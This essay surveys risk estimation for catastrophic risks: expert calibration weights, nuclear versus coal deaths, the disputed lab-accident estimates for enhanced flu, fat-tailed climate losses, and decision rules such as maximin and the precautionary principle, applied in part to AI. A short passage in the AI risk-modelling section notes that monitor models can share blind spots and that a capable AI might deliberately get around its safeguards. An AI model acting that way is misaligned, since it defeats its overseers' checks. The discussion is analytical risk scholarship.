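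Out of 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see about 1 true answer fall below the lowest number, 9 in each of the two middle ranges, and 1 above the highest. To measure how far an expert departs from this, Cooke computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each range, and pᵢ is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which comes from a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. Counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 score about 0.10, and counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 score about 0.00014.

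An expert can be well calibrated just by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow, or informative, the ranges are. It gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. In practice, calibration largely determines the weights. The last of those three experts would have to be more than 700 times as informative as the second to get the same weight, and one expert is rarely more than a few times as informative as another.

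In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared his performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them, they did better in 26. Their combined ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, though somewhat less well calibrated. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

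The weighting seems worth using where good test questions exist, mostly because it gives narrower ranges. It is harder to tell whether experts who do well on questions with known answers also do well on questions nobody can check. For example, an expert may know pump failure rates very well and still be wrong about molten fuel.

### The cost of closing reactors

Reactors also prevent deaths by replacing coal. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power causes 0.03, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

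People dispute both numbers. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl run from a few thousand to about 60,000, depending mainly on whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. But the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths come to 0.6 per terawatt-hour. The coal figure is for European plants around 2000, and modern filters remove much of the pollution. A 2023 study led by Lucas Henneman attributed about 1,600 deaths among older Americans to coal plants in 2020, or around 2 per terawatt-hour. So the gap may be much smaller than a factor of 800, but even fairly clean coal plants remain worse than nuclear power at its highest estimated death rate.

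Germany's response to Fukushima gave researchers a way to estimate the harm caution can do. The country closed 8 of its 17 reactors within months of the accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the grid would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Their 2019 working paper estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

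Closing eight reactors also removes some accident risk. At the observed rate of one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, they would have had a core melt about once in 500 years. To outweigh 1,100 deaths a year, each melt would have to kill 550,000 people, about nine times the highest common estimate for Chernobyl. Accidents also do economic damage, which for Fukushima was something like $200 billion. One such accident every 500 years averages $400 million a year, far less than the cost of the closures.

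One objection is that the 1,100 deaths come from models of how pollution affects health, since individual deaths can't be traced to power plants. The evidence that fine particles kill is strong, so the number is imprecise but the deaths are probably real. A better objection is that the estimate assumes Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants with its reactors still running. If closing the reactors won political support for building renewables faster, it caused fewer deaths than estimated. The number of deaths per year also falls as the grid gets cleaner.

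Nuclear power's low death rate is partly due to strict safety rules, so none of this shows that those rules were a mistake. In the German case, caution meant closing working reactors while coal plants kept running, which almost certainly caused more deaths than it prevented.

### Adapting the method to AI

Researchers are now trying to build similar risk models for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use event trees and fault trees to trace the steps from an AI system to a harm and estimate each step. It points out that most published estimates measure only what an AI model can do. A capability test score is an input to the risk calculation, like a pump's failure rate, and doesn't give the probability of an accident or the number of deaths.

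The main obstacle to applying the classical method to AI is that it requires a list of the ways a system can fail. A pump has only a few, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, have opaque internal logic, and can fail in ways that hide the error. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, partly addresses this by having assessors work through categories such as a system's capabilities, knowledge and access. The assessors trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from the harms. Jackson and colleagues explain that the result is a band of risk with stated assumptions, because there is no failure record from which to calculate a single probability.

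Bands convey uncertainty better than a figure like 1 in 5 billion, but they don't solve the problem of common causes, which may be worse for AI. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may miss the same error, and multiplying their failure rates would be as misleading as it was for generators that one wave could flood. A capable system might also get around its safeguards on purpose, which is closer to sabotage than to mechanical failure. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its totals because it found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

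## Research on enhanced pathogens: accident rates and disputed estimates

Scientists who disagree about the risk of experiments on dangerous viruses have only a handful of recorded infections to work from, whereas Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves fail. In 2014 and 2015, these scientists published estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of tens of millions.

In 2011, the public learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause the next pandemic. Critics worried that a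 laboratory accident would start one.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause research on enhanced pathogens for 60 days, a pause that lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also ordered a study of the experiments' risks and benefits.

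### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how one might calculate the risk of a transmissible bird flu. They started with US laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens, which had reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

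Next they needed the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. One simulation put it at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two steps gives the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or roughly 1 in 1,000

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied this range to a population of about 7 billion and assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, which gives a death toll of 17 million to 1.6 billion. The original paper printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't follow from its inputs, and *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) changed this to 20 million to 1.6 billion. The expected harm is then 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

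They also used a second set of records from a US government institute, which listed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is an infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year, which raises the expected harm to between 10,000 and about 10 million deaths per worker-year.

The top of the main range is roughly 1,000 times the bottom. The assumed death rate accounts for a factor of 60, the chance of spread for 12, and the share of people infected for 1.6. The accident rate adds nothing to the range because the authors treated it as a single number. But that rate is uncertain too, since the record contains only four events, and anything from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year would fit it reasonably well.

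Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high, including better containment and the possibility that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread poorly in people. The result might also be too low. All four infections happened at biosafety level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, because nobody had published separate figures.

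### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier applied the same chain to the Erasmus laboratory and called the risk "negligible". None of the four infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections at less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year, then reduced it for each of the laboratory's precautions. He calculated that, with ten people working there, an infection would pass to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

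The arithmetic is right, so the whole gap comes from the inputs:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the record | 4 | 0, treated as at most 1 | 4 |
| People per laboratory | 34 (the average in the record) | 10 | 3.4 |
| Better containment and training | No adjustment | Assumed | 10 |
| Vaccinated workers | No adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 |
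| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | No adjustment | Assumed | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | 1 contact at most, instead of 100 | 100 |
| Virus less transmissible in people | No adjustment | Assumed | 2 |
| All of these together | | | About 40 million |

Fouchier also thought the assumed death toll unrealistic, partly because doctors may never see mild cases of H5N1, but did not offer another number.

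Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every row. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. The usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of years, or about 0.15%, so the true rate for viruses could be almost as high as the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. They called the factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary. They also argued that vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, not 100. Many of the workers in the original record were already vaccinated or treated promptly, so adjusting for this counts the same protection twice.

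Their best objection is that several of the precautions can fail from a common cause, an unnoticed exposure. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. The table gives these two precautions a combined factor of 500, but if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, they can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. The original laboratory's precautions are of little use to people who handle such material in another laboratory.

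The claim that a ferret virus might not spread well in people is reasonable, but it weakens the case for the research, which was supposed to show what makes a virus dangerous to people. Fouchier had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Fouchier is surely right that a well-run laboratory is safer than the average one. But a figure like 1 in 33 billion depends almost entirely on whether the argument behind it is sound. If there is a 10% chance that most of the reductions are wrong and the true risk is the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the average risk is about 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, that would mean 200 expected deaths a year for each laboratory.

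### Klotz's calculation

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, asked what would follow if Fouchier's infection rate were correct. The chance of at least one infection is

E = 1 − (1 − P)^(yn)

where P is the chance per laboratory-year, y the number of years and n the number of laboratories. Ten people at 1 in 10 million each give a P of 1 in a million. Over 10 years and 30 laboratories, E is then 0.0003. At the 0.2% rate from the US records it would be 45%.

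Klotz then assumed that an infection has a 10% chance of leading to a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. That makes 4,200 expected deaths in total, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30. This does not change the estimate of 14 deaths a year, because the number of laboratories cancels out. Fouchier's better objection was that Klotz accepted his infection rate but not his estimate of onward spread. Klotz's 10% chance of a pandemic is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for onward spread, and using that figure instead reduces the 14 deaths a year to 0.004. Even someone who accepts Fouchier's infection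 rate therefore has to decide whether quarantine and the other safeguards work nearly as well as claimed.

Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines aren't readily available for some bird flus, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab.

### Gryphon and relative risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to do the assessment the government had promised. The assessment took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. Gryphon used fault trees for laboratory accidents and simulations for the outbreaks that might follow (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*).

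NIH had asked for the absolute risk, but Gryphon mostly reported relative risk, comparing work on an altered virus with the same work on a natural one. If *a* is the chance of an accident, *s* the chance that an infection spreads widely and *d* the deaths if it does, the ratio is

(a × s₁ × d₁) / (a × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) / (s₀ × d₀)

where 1 marks the altered virus and 0 the natural one. The unknown accident rate cancels, provided it is the same for both. If an alteration doubles the chance of spread and triples the deaths, the risk is six times as high, whatever the accident rate.

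This showed which experiments deserved the most attention. Greater transmissibility mattered a lot for bird flu, because natural strains can't spread widely among people, but much less for strains that had already caused pandemics. Gryphon also found that a small minority of accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would start a local outbreak, and that few of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

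A ratio can't show whether a risk is acceptable, because that also depends on how large the baseline risk is. Estimates of uplift from AI in biological attacks have the same limitation. Gryphon also used the 1918 flu as a benchmark and found that most altered viruses would pose less risk. That isn't very reassuring, since the 1918 flu killed about 50 million people.

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, admitted that the lack of absolute numbers had left open what level of risk was acceptable. They blamed missing data, since the United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents in high-containment laboratories and apparently nobody knew how many such laboratories there were. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, an incorrect response to an airflow alarm was about 30 times as likely as a fan failure.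 But the only error rates they could find from biological work came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so they took most of the others from nuclear power and aerospace.

Under-reporting makes the accident rate look too low. Undetected infections are missing from the record, and they are also the most likely to spread, because the infected worker goes home as usual. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many laboratories don't routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection.

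Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one US aviation set up after a 1974 crash. Weeks before that crash, a plane from another airline had nearly crashed for the same reason, but the airline had warned only its own pilots, much as happened with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about 0.1% of one NIH institute's budget, would make a big difference. That seems cheap, given that much of the dispute was about missing data.

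Critics also complained about the schedule. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to respond, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* examines only the chapter on accidents.

Even a perfect database might not settle the base rate, because a single event could change it. Fouchier pointed out that more than a century of flu research had produced no recorded releases, but he left open whether the 1977 flu epidemic was one. The 1977 virus closely matched strains from around 1950, which is hard to explain unless someone had kept it frozen. It may have come from a vaccine trial rather than a laboratory leak. The origin of Covid-19, which remains disputed, would affect the base rate even more.

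### What other research could have done

Gryphon judged the benefits of the research by asking whether safer methods could provide them. It found that some gain-of-function work on coronaviruses was critical for developing and testing vaccines and drugs, and said that alternatives existed for other work. But it described the benefits in words and did not estimate lives saved, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits.

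Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued that even a large benefit isn't enough to justify the research, because the money could have paid for other flu research. In an invented example, a program saves 1,000 lives a year and the best safer use of the same money saves 900. Only the additional 100 lives should be weighed against the added risk. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, replied that funding isn't zero-sum, since public concern about flu might bring in extra money for several kinds of study. That may be true, but the extra money could also go to safer research.

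Supporters of the research were more convincing when they argued that the ferret experiments had shown that bird flu can become transmissible between mammals, which might persuade governments to prepare. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect on actual preparations, but CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. It is hard to know whether this helped, because nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began.

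Fouchier argued that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. The more useful comparison is between the risk the research adds and the natural risk it removes. Six laboratories at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would add a 0.06% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic each year, against a natural chance of about 3.3%. If both kinds of pandemic are equally deadly, the research has to reduce the harm from natural ones by about 2% to 20% to make up for the risk it adds. At Fouchier's rates, almost any reduction would be enough.

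### From the 2017 framework to the 2026 ban

The government's biosecurity advisers recommended lifting the pause once a review system was in place, and the health department lifted it in December 2017. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the new framework covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". Officials would weigh each project's risks and benefits, but the definition had no numerical threshold, and officials could not have derived one from Gryphon's ratios.

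A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), states that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks.

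Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the ban can apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Projects that might fall under the ban can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and an independent review. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

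Huxiu's Chinese news feature *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, thought the new US rules could turn out either too loose or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the calculation for a transmissible bird flu is a poor guide to the risk of studying it. Stopping tuberculosis research could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

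## Climate change: deciding when the worst case has no clear limit

The estimates of deaths from a laboratory-made pandemic differed enormously, but none could exceed the world's population. Economists have found it harder to set an upper limit on the losses from climate change. They usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided, averaged over the possible outcomes. The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this average may have no finite value, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

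### The dismal theorem

The argument starts with climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said it was likely between 2 and 4.5°C but could not rule out much higher values. Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and got a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. When he allowed for carbon that warming soils might release, the two temperatures rose to about 10°C and 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

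A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Weitzman (2011), in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves for climate sensitivity, both with an even chance of exceeding 3°C:

| Climate sensitivity above | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
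| 8°C | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The curves agree about ordinary outcomes, which are the ones people have data on, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

Weitzman expected a fat tail because nobody knows how wide the curve of possible outcomes is. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of being more than 5°C above the average is 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 2°C instead, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,600, and nearly all of it comes from the wider curve. Weitzman averaged over every possible width, with no upper limit. The resulting tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the center, much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any amount of data.

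The theorem also requires a measure of how bad a loss is. Economists use utility, a number for how well off people are, and one common formula is U = −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's. Under this formula, an extra dollar is worth 1/C² times as much as it is today, which is 4 times as much if consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen by 99%. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit and utility falls without limit.

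To put the two parts together, write consumption as C = e^(−L), so that L measures the size of the loss. An extra dollar is then worth e^(2L) times as much as today. If the probability of a loss of size L shrinks like 1/L^m, each size of loss adds roughly

e^(2L) / L^m

to the expected value of that dollar. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. With m = 10, the expression is about 0.05 at L = 10 but about 23,000 at L = 20, and it keeps growing, so the total is infinite. Expected utility falls to minus infinity in the same way, which means that the expected loss has no finite value. If L follows a bell curve instead, its probability shrinks faster than e^(2L) grows, and the total is finite.

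Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to make the danger slightly smaller. But a loss of L = 10 would leave people with 1/22,000 of today's consumption, less than a dollar a year for the average person, and they would starve long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything. He meant the theorem to show that economists who cut off the tail before calculating may be leaving out the most important part.

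### Capping the loss

Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate costs and benefits, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs two strong conditions: zero consumption must be infinitely bad, and the tail must be very fat. He found the first condition unrealistic. It implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10²⁰.

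To test the second condition, Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of country-years, but the frequency of collapses fell too quickly with their size for the theorem to hold, unless people are about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C.

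Neither piece of evidence settles the matter. A limit on temperature doesn't establish a limit on damage, since nobody knows how much of the economy would survive 12°C of warming. The countries that collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed. Nordhaus does seem right that the theorem isn't a general law. He also noticed that it doesn't include policies. Even an infinite expected loss doesn't give a reason to choose one policy over another if neither would reduce it.

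The obvious repair is to cap the loss, and Weitzman's original paper already did so. It sets a level of consumption below which everyone dies and puts a finite value, λ, on avoiding that. This works like the value of a statistical life, measured in years of consumption. Someone with a λ of 100 would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. (The $14.2 million that US transport analysts use implies a λ of roughly 200.) Under Weitzman's equations, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

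qλ / (1 + qλ)

| λ | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% chance | Worth paying to remove a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.98% | 50% |

If the end of civilization is worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time, λ should be higher than for one person, but nobody can say by how much. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) made this uncertainty his main answer to proposals for a cap. A cap removes the infinity, but the result then depends on where the cap is set.

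The practical problem is smaller than this suggests. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, describe a simulation in which it is worth paying 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level. If it can fall to a ten-millionth, it is worth paying 99%. But they also cite an estimate that an economy without carbon emissions would cost only 7.4% of world output, so ending emissions is worthwhile in either case. The assumed damage from warming can matter more than the assumed maximum warming. In another study in their survey, it is worth paying only 3% to 5% whether that maximum is 20°C or 50°C, because the study assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce output by just 20%. No comparable cost estimate exists for AI, because nobody knows what it would take to make a very advanced system safe.

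If the value of an extra dollar is capped, a fat tail doesn't guarantee a stronger case for spending. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed probability curve that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. If an extra dollar stops gaining value once warming reaches 6°C, its expected value under Pindyck's formulas is 11 times today's with the thin tail and 9 times with the fat one, because the thin-tailed curve makes moderate warming more likely. If the cap is at 15°C, the expected value is 13 times today's with the thin tail and 17 times with the fat one.

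Pindyck also objected that money spent on preventing one catastrophe can't be spent on preventing another. If there were twelve possible catastrophes and preventing each seemed worth 10% of output, spending that much on every one would take 120% of output. Weitzman had listed about half a dozen possible disasters besides climate change, including "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change was the most worrying.

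Evidence since then has made the extremes look less likely. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity has narrowed to 2.5 to 4°C, according to a blog post, *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025). The highest emissions pathway also now looks unlikely, although Spratt (2026), in *Avoiding 'worse-case' climate warming is big news. But is it true?*, warns that warming may still reach dangerous levels. Nordhaus had counted on people learning more and correcting course. Weitzman objected that about a fifth of any carbon dioxide released is still in the air after 1,000 years, so people might learn too late to act. In simulations that Conte and Kelly describe, people usually have enough time to learn and respond.

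### Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. The mugger raises the offer until the expected gain is more than the wallet is worth.

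Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism. More exactly, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

One way to avoid this problem is to put a ceiling on utility, as some economic models of AI and growth do. Another is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men ignored that risk. But small risks add up when many people face them, as with the risk from chlorinated water in the benzene case. One can apply the threshold to the total risk instead, but then the answer depends on which risks one groups together.

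The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. In his example, someone who can save one life for certain could swap this for a 99% chance of saving ten lives, then for a slightly lower chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, so each looks like an improvement. After 1,375 swaps, the chance is below one in a million. Anyone who prefers the sure life to that last gamble must reject a swap somewhere or have circular preferences. Rejecting a swap means treating the loss of a hundredth of one's chance as more important than a tenfold gain in lives saved.

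Wilkinson also argues that a ceiling on value makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If the value a world can contain is limited, an extra life adds less when more good lives have already been lived, so a choice today might depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt.

These arguments are hard to answer as claims about which gambles are better, but they don't show that anyone should give a mugger money. The mugger's promise is hardly any evidence that paying leads to a vast reward, and keeping the wallet might just as easily lead to one.

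A risk of several percent is too large to compare to Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do with worries about climate change or AI. Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the IPCC's phrase "extremely unlikely" covers anything from 0 to 5%, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. At a probability of 5%, Weitzman's formula justifies paying a third of consumption with a λ of only 10, whereas at one in a quadrillion, λ would have to exceed 100 trillion to justify paying even a tenth.

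"Several percent" may well be a bad estimate, but that is a dispute about evidence, which a rule for tiny probabilities won't settle. The comparison is stronger for individuals than for governments, which can change the odds much more. One person's donation may have only a tiny chance of preventing a disaster, even if the disaster is fairly likely.

### Choosing without a probability

If nobody can agree on a probability, there are rules that use less information. Take an invented technology that is either safe or dangerous. The numbers are thousands of lives saved, or lost if negative:

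| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Average at a 2% chance of danger | Average at a 20% chance of danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −400 | 90 | 0 | 400 |
| Release with limits | 80 | −60 | 77 | 52 | 60 |
| Small pilot | 50 | −20 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who trusts the 2% figure and maximizes expected value will choose full release. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the ban. Probability plays no part in this rule, so the choice would still be the ban if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

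Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result any option would have produced in the same circumstances. Banning a safe technology, for instance, has a regret of 100,000 lives, the number that full release would have saved. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the pilot. An odd flaw of the rule is that removing a rejected option can change the choice. If the ban becomes illegal, the best possible result with a dangerous technology is the pilot's −20. The largest regret for release with limits then falls to 40, and the choice switches from the pilot to release with limits.

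Robust decision making means looking for an option that does acceptably well under a wide range of assumptions. If the goal is to save at least 50,000 lives on average at any chance of danger up to 20%, only release with limits meets it. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* applies a related idea to climate change by evaluating how well policies meet set goals when experts' models disagree. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the goal and the range. If the range extends to 25%, for example, no option in the table meets the goal.

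Release with limits seems the best choice here for anyone who can't tell whether the danger is 2% or 20%. It gives up 13,000 lives if 2% is right and gains 52,000 if 20% is right. Expected value also favors it when the chance of danger is above about 5.6%, so much of the disagreement between the rules comes from the 2% figure.

### The precautionary principle

People use the name "precautionary principle" for several different rules. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments can't postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which option in the table to choose. A strong version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which leads to the ban.

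A middle approach is to set a limit on harm and choose the best option within it. If no option may risk more than 100,000 deaths, full release is ruled out, and release with limits has the highest expected value of the remaining options. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* similarly uses the latest version of Nordhaus's climate model to compare the policy that maximizes economic welfare with the best policy that also keeps warming below 2°C.

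The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything, because precautions create risks too. Germany's reactor closures, for example, were a precaution that created risks. Suppose the technology in the table could, even in a pilot, stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill 500,000 people. The ban would then have the worst possible outcome in the table, so maximin would rule it out.

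In a 2020 article, Sunstein called maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but thought it could make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and either the distribution has a fat tail or nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he worried about precautions that are very expensive or give up very large gains. He also noted that a new technology may have an unknown chance of producing a "miracle", which maximin ignores.

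Some recent proposals about AI resemble these rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a strong precautionary rule: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Supporters can argue that the ban meets Sunstein's limit on what a precaution may give up, because people would keep the benefits of existing AI. But if superintelligence would cure major diseases much sooner, waiting could mean a great deal of avoidable illness and death.

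Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors also appealed to the precautionary principle in 2025, when they proposed building "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. This would add a new option, and if it were safer and kept most of the benefits, it would be worth more than a better rule for choosing among the existing options. It is not yet clear whether such a system can be built or would stay competitive with AI that pursues goals.

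Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to robust decision making in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe too unreliable for cost-benefit analysis, and prefer policies that help under many views of the future, such as stronger defenses against cyberattacks. Those policies seem worth having on almost any view, but whether they are enough depends on which futures one considers. Better cyber defenses might do little against a highly capable system that its developers had lost control of.

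## Past technologies as a guide to the risks of AI

Decision rules that avoid a single probability still need a plausible range for the danger, and many people look to history for that range. Some point to scares that came to nothing, and others to asbestos, which builders kept using for decades after doctors linked it to lung disease. These examples show that warnings can be wrong and that people can ignore correct ones, but not how often either happens.

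### False alarms and late warnings

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked at 88 health and environmental scares that critics had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk didn't exist.

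| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
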